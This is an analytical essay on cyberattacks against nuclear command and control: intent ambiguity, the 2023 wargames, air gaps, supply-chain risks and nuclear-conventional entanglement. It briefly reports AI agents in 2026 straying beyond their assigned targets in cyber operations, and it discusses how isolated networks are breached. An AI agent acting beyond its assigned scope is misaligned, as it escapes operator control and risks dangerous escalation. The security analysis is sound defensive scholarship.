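Investigators who find an intruder still have to work out what the intruder wanted. A spy and a saboteur both need to get in, map the network, learn how it works and keep a way back. Gartzke and Lindsay note that disruptive attacks use many of the same methods as reconnaissance, which makes intent especially hard to judge. The same state may also want both to spy and to sabotage. Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that states have reasons to penetrate an adversary's NC3 for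 intelligence in peacetime and to help disarm that adversary in wartime.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this ambiguity matters. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone examines the code, that an intruder is preparing an attack and not just spying. Let *a* be the probability of finding this particular evidence if the intruder is preparing an attack, and *s* the probability of finding it if the intruder is spying. Then

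P(attack | evidence) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

If investigators are equally likely to find a piece of code whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, they learn from it that someone is inside, but it doesn't change their estimate of the intruder's purpose. Suppose that, before finding the code, they would put the chance of attack preparation at 5% in peacetime and 40% in a crisis. After finding the same code on the same machine, their estimate would still be 5% in peacetime and 40% in a crisis. Better evidence helps, but it has to be much more likely under one purpose than the other to change the estimate substantially.

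| How the evidence bears on the two explanations | Reading in peacetime | Reading in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 times likelier if the intruder is spying | 0.4% | 5% |
| Equally likely either way | 5% | 40% |
| Twice as likely if the intruder is preparing an attack | 10% | 57% |
| Ten times likelier if the intruder is preparing an attack | 34% | 87% |

The probabilities are made up, but the pattern does not depend on them. In this example, investigators in a crisis would need evidence about 13 times as likely to come from spying as from preparation for an attack to bring their suspicion down to its peacetime level. Such evidence is hard to imagine. Finding code that can only copy files would not be enough, because an intruder with a way back in could add destructive code later.

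An intrusion discovered during a crisis may be years old. Gartzke and Lindsay expect states to begin such operations months or years before they make any open threat. If investigators could date the break-in to a quiet period, they would have good grounds for thinking that it began as spying. That would offer only limited reassurance, because a state that broke in to spy can use the same access to attack once war looks likely. The state responsible may also not have intended the intrusion at all, as when AI agents strayed beyond their assigned targets in 2026.

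A 40% chance of an impending attack would not lead a sensible government to launch nuclear weapons, but it could easily lead to smaller steps, such as putting forces on alert. If *C* is the harm from acting when no attack is coming, and *L* is the harm from waiting when one is, acting makes sense once the probability of attack exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as a mistaken wait, the government should launch only if it is more than 99% sure of an attack. But if putting forces on alert by mistake is only a tenth as bad as being caught unready, the threshold for an alert is about 9%, so a 40% chance of attack justifies an alert and a 5% chance does not. The other side sees the alert, raises its own estimate of the chance of an attack, and may respond in the same way.

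### Threats that must be shown and tools that must be hidden

Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about intrusions into nuclear systems that a government fails to detect, while most writers on this subject worry about how it will respond to the ones it finds. Their argument starts from a theory of war in which countries fight partly because they disagree about who would win. If both sides knew the likely result, they could usually find a settlement that each preferred to fighting.

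Nuclear weapons make this kind of agreement easier because a country can reveal them without weakening them much. An enemy who knows the number and type of a country's missiles still cannot stop all of them, and a single one could destroy a capital. The Soviet Union, which was secretive about almost everything else, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases.

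A cyber capability loses its value when its owner reveals it. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the Stuxnet program used against Iran took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that software companies patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that can secretly disable an enemy's command system therefore cannot use this ability as a warning, because a threat detailed enough to be believed would let the enemy fix the problem, and a vague one would give the enemy no reason to believe it.

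In a crisis, the state with the secret access knows it does not have to back down. Its opponent does not think it has to back down either, because it does not know that its deterrent no longer works. Each side pushes further than it would if both had the same information. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between unequal countries, such as the United States and North Korea, where the stronger side could probably gain access and the weaker side might not notice.

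Discovering an intrusion into a nuclear command and control system could have mixed effects. A target that cannot remove the intruder might accept a settlement because it now knows that its position is weaker than it thought, or it might launch its nuclear weapons while it still can. If it removes the intruder, the military balance returns to what it was, but the target has learned something alarming about the other side's intentions. A government that wrongly believes its system is compromised may react in the same ways, and an adversary could encourage that belief as a bluff.

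This argument depends on the attacker's leaders trusting their hidden advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay's own account of nuclear weapons gives those leaders little reason to do so. A cyberattack that stopped nine missiles in ten would still leave one, and the attacker could not test the operation in advance without risking discovery. Leaders who thought this through would be almost as cautious as if they had no access. Gartzke and Lindsay claim only that such operations slightly raise a very small risk of nuclear war, which they think matters because the consequences would be so large.

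### The 2023 wargames

Schneider and her colleagues tested how people behave when they have such an advantage or know that an opponent has one. Over about two years they ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Most players were American, and a little over half were senior professionals. About 15% described themselves as cyber experts and a similar share as nuclear experts.

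Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power called Our State. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor, Other State, stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, Other State invades and readies its nuclear forces. Teams chose from a list of 16 possible actions and wrote a plan. They had no live opponent and did not learn how their plans turned out, so the researchers could compare every team's decisions directly.

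The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four starting positions. Some teams had an "exploit", a way into Other State's NC3 that would probably succeed, would cut off its ability to launch nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time, and would be fairly hard to trace. Some learned, in nearly identical wording, that Other State had the same kind of access to their own NC3. The rest had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither.

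| Starting position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | None |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only 9% did in the second, and all of them had the exploit. If the teams were spread evenly over the four positions, about six of the teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit alone and three had both. That difference could easily be chance. The difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one, about nine to none, is less likely to be.

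In the second scenario, a little over 30% of the teams without the exploit also planned a cyberattack on Other State's NC3, although nothing in their briefing suggested that they could carry one out. Knowing that Other State could respond in kind made teams more careful only in the first scenario, when the stakes were low. There, teams that were themselves vulnerable used the exploit about half as often as teams that were not. In the second scenario, they used it slightly more often.

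The exploit often led to wider attacks. In their plans for the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign against Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its NC3. Many players said in surveys that they chose the exploit to limit Other State's ability to launch. One team planned to disable the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, and then force Other State to surrender.

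The teams that knew they were vulnerable did not behave as the use-it-or-lose-it theory predicts. The briefing described an attack that Other State could make but had not yet made, so these teams could have launched while their weapons still worked. None of the teams with only the vulnerability launched, and no team's plan gave fear of its own vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players on the vulnerability-only teams, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several said this was because they doubted their weapons would work.

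Many teams instead planned to take the risk of delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating it, so that a cyberattack on central command could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to inform Other State of this. Under that policy, a cyber operation that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war.

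Several features of the game limit what it can show about real governments. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, so the researchers tested whether even an extreme one would, using an exploit stronger than any that a state is likely to have. The two countries were exact equals and had no allies. The two scenarios together took about three hours, so nobody faced a ten-minute deadline. The game tested only the threat of losing contact with forces. No team received a false warning or corrupted data, so the game provides no evidence about the kind of interference that Schneider now considers the most dangerous.

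Within those limits, the results change the emphasis of the second premise. They provide little support for the idea that a frightened government will launch first, and more for the idea that a confident attacker will take greater risks. If trained models let more governments obtain a working exploit, more of them would be in the position of the teams that used nuclear weapons. Fear is still dangerous because it leads to precautions that would be harder to observe than a launch and hard to reverse quickly.

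### Whether the record of restraint applies

Most research on real cyber conflict is reassuring. Schneider reviews statistical studies of cyber incidents, studies of cyber operations during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments, and finds that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. In some cases they may calm a crisis by giving leaders an option short of force. Joshua Rovner and Tyler Moore concluded that states use cyber capabilities publicly and see little blowback, but *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (Buchanan 2017) rejects the argument as Rovner had presented it.

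There is no public record of a cyberattack on a nuclear command system in use, so none of these studies could include one. The pattern they found in attacks on power grids, companies and government offices may not hold for a target that states have avoided, or have attacked without anyone noticing. Cyber operations may have been mild partly because governments have kept away from the targets most likely to provoke a violent response. Whether the pattern applies to NC3 therefore depends on why operations elsewhere have been mild, and Schneider lists several explanations.

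Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke have emphasized that the physical effects of cyber operations are limited and often temporary. A government whose power grid fails for an afternoon can wait for it to come back. This reason for restraint is weakest for NC3, where the most important decisions may take less than half an hour and a short outage at the wrong time could matter as much as a permanent one. They are generally sceptical about cyberwar but make an exception for nuclear systems, though their reason is that nuclear threats need to be visible.

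Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are clumsy tools of coercion because states find it difficult to create exploits and keep them working. This applies fully to NC3, and Schneider considers the central command nodes the hardest targets of all. The difficulty is a reason to expect few successful attacks, but it offers little reassurance about the consequences of one that succeeds. Trained models have also started to reduce that difficulty, at least for the outer parts of the system.

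Sarah Kreps and Schneider offer another explanation, which is that people react less emotionally to cyberattacks than to more visible uses of force. The wargames are consistent with this, since teams that learned of a hidden threat to their nuclear forces did not lash out. But those teams learned of it from a calm intelligence report. A leader who discovered the intrusion when the screens went blank in the middle of a war might feel very differently.

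Lindsay and Joseph Nye suggest that countries hold back from attacking shared civilian and military systems because they depend on those systems themselves. This could protect the commercial satellites and cables that carry some nuclear traffic, since an attacker may need them too. It does not protect a closed military network that nobody else uses. The entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems might therefore help prevent an attack, even though it makes any attack that does happen more dangerous.

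The calm record of past cyber operations could add to the danger if leaders assume that it also applies to nuclear systems. Many wargame players said they used the exploit because they considered it less escalatory than an air strike or an invasion. Some thought nobody would trace it to them, although the briefing warned that this might eventually happen. They judged the operation from their own side, but the target government, if it found the intrusion, would have to judge it during an invasion and with its weapons possibly disabled.

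## Cutting the network connections

The third premise, that separation reduces compromise, seems almost self-evident when separation means complete isolation, because an attacker cannot send anything over a connection that does not exist. But NC3 has to carry messages between distant places, and a state that cut every connection would lose contact with its missile crews. In practice, isolation means removing some connections and protecting the rest.

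Specialists disagree about how well protected the American system is. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey (2019) lists four views he often heard. Some people thought air gaps and 1970s technology kept the system safe, while others thought adversaries were probably already inside it. Some were so worried that they wanted the United States and Russia to take land-based missiles off alert, and the rest said they did not know. Harvey adds that very few people really understand the problem, and that secrecy often keeps experts in cyberattack and cyberdefense from sharing ideas.

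### What counts as isolation

NC3 is isolated if there is no usable data path between it and the networks where machine-learning cyber tools run. A data path is any route by which information can pass between computers on the two sides. Cables and radio links are data paths, and so is a memory stick, or a laptop that a technician plugs in at one site and later at another. A path is usable if an attacker can make it carry data they choose. Since anyone can run a machine-learning tool over the internet, NC3 would have to stay apart from the internet, everything that connects to it, and any defense network where the state runs such tools.

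The term "air gap" can mislead. In *COVID-bit*, a paper on leaks from isolated computers, Guri (2022) notes that it usually means separation from outside networks such as the internet, but sometimes means separation from any less secure network, public or not. Only the second sense amounts to isolation, because a command network with no internet connection may still exchange files with an office network that has one.

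Encryption stops people who intercept a message from reading it, and related codes let the receiver detect changes made on the way. Encryption leaves the path open, though, and an intruder who controls the sending computer can send messages with the same protection as real ones. Access control restricts a path to certain people and programs, so it fails when an attacker steals an account or finds a flaw in the software that does the checking. Classification restricts who may read information but doesn't change which computers are connected. A harmful program that gets onto the Pentagon's SIPRNet, which carries information classified up to Secret, can still spread through it.

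A radio receiver waiting for launch orders can never be strictly air-gapped, because its antenna picks up whatever anyone transmits on its frequency. It has to use cryptography to reject every signal that lacks a valid code. Emergency action messages are short, so a device that accepts only that one fixed kind of message can be very simple.

### What each measure stops

An air gap stops attacks that need a live connection, such as those that AI models carried out through hours of trial and error in AISI's cyber ranges. An attacker then needs a person or an object to carry the attack across the gap.

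A one-way data link is usually an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software does. A link into a warning center lets sensor data in but nothing out, and an attacker who sends something harmful through it gets no reply showing whether it worked. With a link pointing outward, the center can report its status without letting anything in. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, which is a drawback for a system whose orders must get through.

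Where data has to go both ways, a state can put a checking device between the two networks. The device passes only data in a fixed format, such as a wind speed that must be a number within a certain range, and discards everything else. This blocks most attempts to hide a program inside a document. It does not stop a false but plausible wind speed, and the device's own software may have flaws.

Designers therefore try to minimize the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. Suppose the rule is that no missile launches without a valid code, and one small device both checks the code and controls the launch circuit. An intruder who took over every other computer in the bunker still could not break the rule, although the crew might see false information on their screens.

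The size of a program matters because people can examine only so much code. The F-35 fighter, which will carry nuclear bombs for NATO, needs at least eight million lines, according to Herbert Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021). Lin quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said that one way to design software is to make it "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies".

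Engineers can prove mathematically that a small enough program does what its specification requires for every possible input, a method called formal verification. In 2009 researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Formal verification is probably the best defense against models that search for flaws, because it rules out whole classes of flaw. But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described and that the specification is right. A verified warning display would meet its specification and still show a false attack if the sensors supplied false data.

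Backup channels protect the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Harvey writes that NC3 tries to provide two physically distinct links between the President and the forces, so an attacker would have to block both. He also suggests considering a bare-bones, secret system kept offline until an emergency. He concedes that this has serious downsides but does not list them. A secret backup cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it, and crews would get little practice with it. Any backup that can carry a launch order also gives an intruder another way to send a false one, so it does not help the "never" half and could weaken it.

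None of these measures helps much if the equipment arrives already compromised. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer 2018), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that secure factories make many key parts of nuclear weapons, but that nobody should assume the parts in NC3 are immune to tampering. It recommends more diverse suppliers and more testing of components. Using more diverse suppliers makes it less likely that one corrupted part will disable everything, but it also gives attackers more companies to try.

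### Where data must still cross

Even if a state adopted all these measures, missile warnings would still have to travel from satellites to warning centers, a President's orders would still have to reach crews, and the equipment at every stage would still need supplies from outside.

| What crosses the boundary | Why the state needs it | Measure that helps most | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
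| Sensor feeds | The warning center has only minutes to judge an attack | One-way link into the center | False readings that look plausible |
| Software updates | Engineers must correct faults and close known flaws | Trial on a separate copy before installation | Malware that stays dormant during the trial |
| Maintenance laptops | Technicians must diagnose failures | Machines that never leave the site | Malware in new tools or spare parts |
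| Cryptographic keys | Crews must be able to recognize a genuine order | Delivery by hand, with two people present | Keys stolen or altered where they were made |
| Weather and targeting data | Strike plans go out of date | Checked transfer in a fixed format | Wrong values within the normal range |
| People | Shifts change and contractors visit | Vetting, searches and the two-person rule | A mistake by someone loyal |

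Software updates are probably the hardest of these to secure. The recipient can check that an update came from the supplier, but the check does not help if the attacker is inside the supplier's network. This happened in the 2020 SolarWinds breach, when attackers hid malware in updates to a widely used network management product. The Department of Energy, which maintains American warheads, said the malware had reached only its business networks. Lin notes that security specialists often find such networks less separate than their owners claim.

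A state could refuse updates altogether, and some operators of old equipment more or less do. That keeps out corrupted updates but leaves every known flaw unpatched. As models get better at finding flaws, refusing updates becomes more dangerous, but so does accepting them from a supplier whose own network is easier to break into.

Vetting works better against disloyalty than against carelessness. Harvey describes a strict program that checks the reliability of everyone who secures, maintains or operates nuclear forces. Such a program might identify a technician with debts or a grudge, but it is much less likely to identify a reliable technician who will one day use the wrong memory stick by mistake.

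The stages of a nuclear decision also differ in how much isolation they allow. A missile crew needs to receive only a short code, but the President's conference requires much more data, and the amount is growing. Harvey compares the Cold War decision to a multiple-choice test, in which the President picked from a few major attack options. He thinks a limited nuclear war would be more like an essay test, with long consultations among advisers, allied leaders and possibly adversaries. He expects these consultations to require secure voice, video and data links with roughly the capacity of a fast internet connection. The government could not isolate those links as thoroughly as a launch receiver, so a President might be misled over them and then send an authentic order over the better-isolated launch links.

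### How isolated networks have failed

Guri lists eight attack programs that targeted isolated facilities, including military, diplomatic and industrial ones. The list shows that air gaps can fail but not how often, because nobody counts the isolated networks that were never infected, and some victims may not know they were infected.

In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz infected classified US military networks. Attackers tricked an employee into plugging in an infected USB drive, and the worm then copied itself from machine to machine. Machine learning would probably not have changed the outcome, because the attack got in through one person's mistake. A trained model might have helped the attackers choose whom to deceive, or write a worm that was harder to detect.

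Stuxnet had a harder task than Agent.btz because it had to find and damage particular equipment in an Iranian enrichment plant. The program was only about 500 kilobytes, and it could spread between computers with no internet connection. It succeeded without machine learning, which would have lowered the cost more than it changed the result. Stuxnet relied on previously unknown flaws in commercial software, and models have become very good at finding those. They would have helped less with learning how the plant had arranged its centrifuges, which required spies. A similar operation today would still be difficult, but more states could afford to try it.

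In Guri's own experiments, a program already on an isolated computer sent data out by making the machine give off faint radio signals. A phone or laptop with a cheap antenna could pick them up from two meters away or more. The fastest transmission was 1,000 bits per second, so the technique threatens small secrets much more than large files. At that speed, a 256-bit cryptographic key would leak in about a quarter of a second, while a one-megabyte document would take more than two hours.

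The attacker would first have to get the program onto the computer and a receiver into or near the room. A model might help recover a weak signal from background noise, but it does not solve either of those problems. Guri's tests took place in a laboratory, whereas staff at a guarded command center can ban phones and shield the rooms. Shielding does not always work, since other researchers have leaked data from shielded computers.

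### Replacing hardwired links with networks

Lin agrees with the Department of Defense that NC3 has been hard to attack because it is isolated, and he attributes this isolation mainly to its layout, not the age of its parts. NC3 consists largely of hardwired links that each connect two fixed points, and even new components plug into that old layout. An intruder who compromised one link would not automatically reach the others.

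The planned move to internet protocols, which Strategic Command was already working on in 2014, will replace these links with a network. A network can use internet protocols without connecting to the internet, so a modern NC3 could still have an air gap. But an intruder, or malware from an infected memory stick, could move through the network more easily. Accidentally connecting it to an outside network would also expose more of the system than before.

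Lin worries at least as much about complexity. A system that does more needs more code, which usually brings more flaws. Systems are also most vulnerable when they are new, because users have not had time to find the kinds of problems that decades of operation exposed in older ones. Hays adds that the risk is growing where old and new equipment connect, because those points are exposed to malware and false signals.

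Findings from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, support these worries in the wider military. GAO reported that the Pentagon routinely found serious cyber weaknesses while testing weapons under development, according to HSToday's *Defense Dept Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. Lin adds that the testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, and that they tested only some of the weapons and sometimes could not examine a contractor's proprietary software. These results cover weapons in general and provide little direct evidence about NC3, but the same department is buying both.

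The United States is replacing much of its nuclear force at once, from missiles and aircraft to command and communications, according to Gebara's (2026) testimony to Congress for the Air Force. The largest project is Sentinel, which will replace the Minuteman III missile and more than 600 facilities, including silos and command bunkers. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) describes Sentinel as software-intensive and reports that the Air Force and its contractor had not finalized the software design. Delays may keep Minuteman III in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. In July, the trade publication ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported that GAO's annual review of weapons programs still found serious cost, schedule and design problems.

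GAO was concerned mainly with cost, delay and the condition of old parts, but its findings also matter for isolation. The delay will keep the older missile system, which depends less on software, in use for longer. It will also prolong the period when old and new equipment run side by side and are connected. Because the Sentinel software is unfinished, the Air Force can still drop parts it decides are unnecessary. Lin recommends running old and new components in parallel for a long time and checking the new outputs against the old ones. That would be expensive, and the comparison would need a carefully protected connection.

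According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, officials told GAO that today's warheads generally contain little information technology at risk because they are so old, but that those entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. A GAO summary describes efforts to address cyber risks to particular weapons as still at an early stage. In January 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General opened a review of NC3 itself, the *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity*, which will assess how effectively the department has reduced the risks to its most exposed command systems.

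### Protecting a smaller part of the force

The idea of isolating only part of the armed forces is older than the worry about machine learning. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, could not be confident that critical military computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent, according to Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer. The board knew of no technical approach that would protect the whole department.

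The Defense Science Board recommended dividing U.S. forces into segments so that the key elements could survive a full-scale cyberattack, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense*. The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013), a commentary on the board's report, includes nuclear forces and a portion of the other forces in the protected part. In 2017 a second board study proposed a "thin line" of nuclear and conventional strike systems able to withstand cyberattack.

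This advice makes sense as engineering, because a smaller system has fewer connections to guard and less code to check. Deciding what to leave out is harder. Lin suggests defining the minimum that nuclear operations require and building a simple system around it. In his example, bomber crews might lose the ability to report damage or receive new targets in flight. He would keep some functions that add complexity, such as the sensors that prevent a warhead from exploding until it has been through the conditions of a real delivery. He expects designers to make dozens or even hundreds of such choices.

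Harvey wants the system to do more. He values two-way links with bombers because they allow commanders to recall the aircraft or learn what damage a strike has done, and his account of limited nuclear war depends on the President having a great deal of information. Even a very simple system could carry a recall order, since it can be as short as an order to attack. Damage reports and video conferences require more connections. A state could carry these on a separate network, so that an intruder there could mislead the President but not reach the launch system. Much of the equipment also serves conventional forces, which would make any separation harder.

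### How far isolation lowers the risk

Isolating a command network might prevent more break-ins as attacks get easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year a connected network has a 5% chance of a break-in over its outside connections, a 1% chance of one through suppliers, and a 0.5% chance of one through insiders or devices that people carry in. Isolation removes the 5% risk. If these routes are independent, isolation lowers the yearly chance of at least one break-in from about 6.4% to 1.5%. If trained models triple the chances for outside connections and suppliers but don't affect the insider route, isolation lowers it from about 18% to 3.5%.

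| | Connected network | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Before attacks get cheaper | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| After attacks get cheaper | 18.0% | 3.5% |

Isolation cuts the risk by about four-fifths in both rows, and it prevents more break-ins when attacks are cheap. But cheaper attacks still more than double the risk to the isolated network, because its suppliers work on ordinary networks that models can attack. A state that isolated its command system but neglected its contractors' security could lose much of the gain over time.

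The example may also overstate the benefits of isolation by assuming that nothing else changes. Isolated networks tend to get updates late, and people who trust the air gap may stop looking for intruders. Harvey thinks operators should assume that the adversary is already inside and learn to work around it. Lin similarly wants them to take the precautions they would on a network they knew was compromised, although he admits that this would be slow and inconvenient. He also notes that users often switch off security measures that get in their way. Whether trained models should help monitor activity inside the network is a separate dispute.

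Isolation probably works best against intruders that are not targeting NC3. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which spread indiscriminately, infected the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio and kept its operators from seeing sensitive information about the reactor core for five hours. An AI agent that strays from its assigned targets is similar, because it usually has nobody to carry it into an isolated system. Cutting the network connection removes nearly all of the danger from accidents like these.

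Cutting network connections leaves other dangers. NC3 draws electricity from civilian grids, which an attacker could disrupt without touching a command network. False sensor data can pass through a working one-way link. An adversary could also falsely claim to have planted malware during manufacture, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that such a claim, if credible, could have the same effect as real malware. A government could not disprove the claim by disconnecting its command system, because the malware would have arrived with the parts. It would have to take suspect equipment out of service and test it, possibly during a crisis, and the backup might come from the same supplier.

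## Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces

A state that wants to separate its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to decide which systems belong to it, and estimates of the American total vary. The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 systems in May 2025 and 250 when it updated the same primer eight months later. The Pentagon is unlikely to have built 46 new systems in that time, so the increase more probably reflects a change in which systems were counted as NC3.

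Many systems now serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Researchers call this sharing of satellites, radars, networks or command posts "entanglement". General Gebara, who oversees nuclear integration for the Air Force, told an interviewer in 2024 that when he was a lieutenant the nuclear command system was "completely separate" from the conventional one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

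Some writers also count missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and bases that house both forces. Bahney and Péczeli (2021), in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, considered all of these for a Strategic Command study and concluded that shared command and warning systems are the main danger. The great powers have had dual-capable weapons and shared bases for decades without nuclear escalation.

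### How a conventional war reaches nuclear systems

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) is the best-known warning about entanglement. In a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack the satellites, radars and communications that guide the other's conventional forces. Some of that equipment also serves nuclear forces, so the attacks would weaken nuclear command even if nobody intended that. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these strikes "incidental attacks". He adds that the United States cut spare capacity from its nuclear command system after the Cold War to save money, which makes each loss more serious.

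Acton describes three ways the victim might then escalate. One is crisis instability, in which a government fears for the survival of its nuclear forces. If the United States destroyed Russian early-warning satellites, Moscow might begin preparing its land-based missiles for launch, according to *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018). Russia would probably not launch them until ground radars confirmed an attack or an enemy destroyed the radars, according to Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, which presents Russian and Chinese views.

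Shared systems can also lead to misinterpreted warning, in which a government wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. For example, China might blind American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defenses. Washington could mistake this for an attempt to disable the defenses that protect American territory from a small nuclear strike.

Acton calls the last one the damage-limitation window. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it could before the enemy launched them. That would take excellent sensors and communications, so leaders who saw those systems under attack might feel they had to act at once or lose the option. In a preface he added later, Acton says he thinks the operation would fail against China or Russia. He worries that leaders might not understand how little it could achieve.

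None of this requires hacking, but Acton thinks cyber operations make it worse because the target may mistake spying for sabotage. If the system is shared, even investigators who could prove that an intruder meant to do damage would not know whether the attack was aimed at the air force or the nuclear deterrent.

### Whether leaders would respond this way

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that entanglement does not pose a significant risk. They say most theories of it rely on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. A government under attack could also surrender, negotiate, fight on with conventional forces, or send its submarines to sea. Striking first at an enemy that can retaliate would invite the attack the government feared.

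They also doubt that a victim would have time to escalate. If radar picks up a bomber 100 kilometers away flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour, the victim has six minutes to identify it, inform its leaders, decide, and launch. They find no case in which dual-capable systems led to nuclear escalation in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan.

These points are a strong reply to the worry that a frightened government would deliberately strike first, and the 2023 wargames support them. They answer the rest of Acton's argument less well. The six-minute calculation applies to a bomber, but a country that loses a warning satellite may have hours or days to misjudge the reason. Leaders who misread a warning believe the other side has already decided on a nuclear attack, so the fear of provoking one restrains them less. No two nuclear powers have yet fought a war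 in which both attacked each other's satellites and networks from the start, so history offers limited reassurance.

Kroenig and Massa concede that a threatened state might put forces on alert or delegate launch authority, and that this could plausibly cause an accident, but they treat it as a side issue. Yet many wargame teams planned this kind of delegation, so it is the part of the theory with the most experimental support.

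Chinese experts tend to worry less than Acton does. In the Russia Matters material, Tong Zhao and Li Bin say the risks are real and growing, but that Chinese policy choices make them "somewhat less serious" than many foreign experts believe. Their 2018 paper with Acton notes that almost all Chinese analysts trust their country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. It also warns that steps China might take to protect its weapons, such as dispersing mobile missiles, could still look to Washington like preparations to use them.

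### Four hard cases

To decide whether a system belongs to NC3, a government could ask what its nuclear forces would lose if the system failed or supplied false data. They would often lose some of their capability, but not all of it.

An early-warning satellite detects the heat of a missile's engine, whatever the missile carries. Bahney and Péczeli write that American early-warning satellites have strategic, tactical and intelligence missions. Even if the United States bought a second set for nuclear warning alone, those satellites would also detect conventional missiles, so an enemy planning a conventional missile attack would still want to blind them. An opponent's choices can also give a satellite a new role. Acton expects that if the United States deployed conventional boost-glide weapons, which early-warning radars can hardly detect, Russian warning satellites would become the best means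 of detecting them, and therefore targets in a conventional war. Reserving a sensor for nuclear use does little to protect it, but a state has more control over where the sensor's data goes.

A dual-capable bomber has a nuclear mission only some of the time, and its command system is shared because the Air Force needs to reach the same aircraft for both nuclear and conventional missions. Partial separation is possible, since a receiver that accepts only emergency action messages need not share any software with the radio that delivers conventional targets. The crew would still depend on shared navigation and displays, and Schneider warns that a cyberattack on these during an alert could create panic and confusion.

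A commercial satellite link is probably the easiest case, provided that nuclear forces can do without it. If the military encrypts and authenticates messages before they reach the company's network, an intruder there could delay or block them but not forge them. The link becomes a more serious part of NC3 once the military removes the alternatives and comes to depend on it.

The vulnerability of satellites also limits how far nuclear forces can depend on such links. According to a 2024 Atlantic Council report by Hays and Sarah Mineiro, a high-altitude nuclear explosion would raise peak radiation in parts of the Earth's radiation belts by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and most low-orbit satellites without special protection would fail within weeks or months. Most commercial networks would therefore be least dependable after the kind of attack that a second-strike capability has to survive.

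Shared data centers are the hardest case. Schneider describes centers that process data from many sensors, whatever their mission, and pass warnings to the people who handle nuclear decisions. These centers rely increasingly on machine learning. A nuclear warning might pass through the same computers and models as conventional targeting data. Isolation and exclusion would both fail there, and non-targeting would be hard to follow because an enemy would have good conventional military reasons to attack such a center.

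### Joining the command networks

The United States is planning more shared systems. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies, so that an Army battery could fire on a target that a Navy aircraft had found. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that the 2022 strategy for the national version, JADC2, had three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", with artificial intelligence at the center of the second. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort was to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Its implementation plan was also meant to integrate conventional and nuclear command better, according to Shephard Media's *JADC2 Implementation Plan marks step towards US multi-domain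 operations*.

Gebara supports linking nuclear and conventional systems so that nuclear communications can survive an attack. The military could once put a multibillion-dollar satellite in a high orbit and not worry about it, because nobody could reach it. Russia and China are now developing ways to attack satellites, so he wants nuclear messages to have other routes if one fails. He does not want nuclear command to copy everything from conventional command, and expects it to have "a lot less automation."

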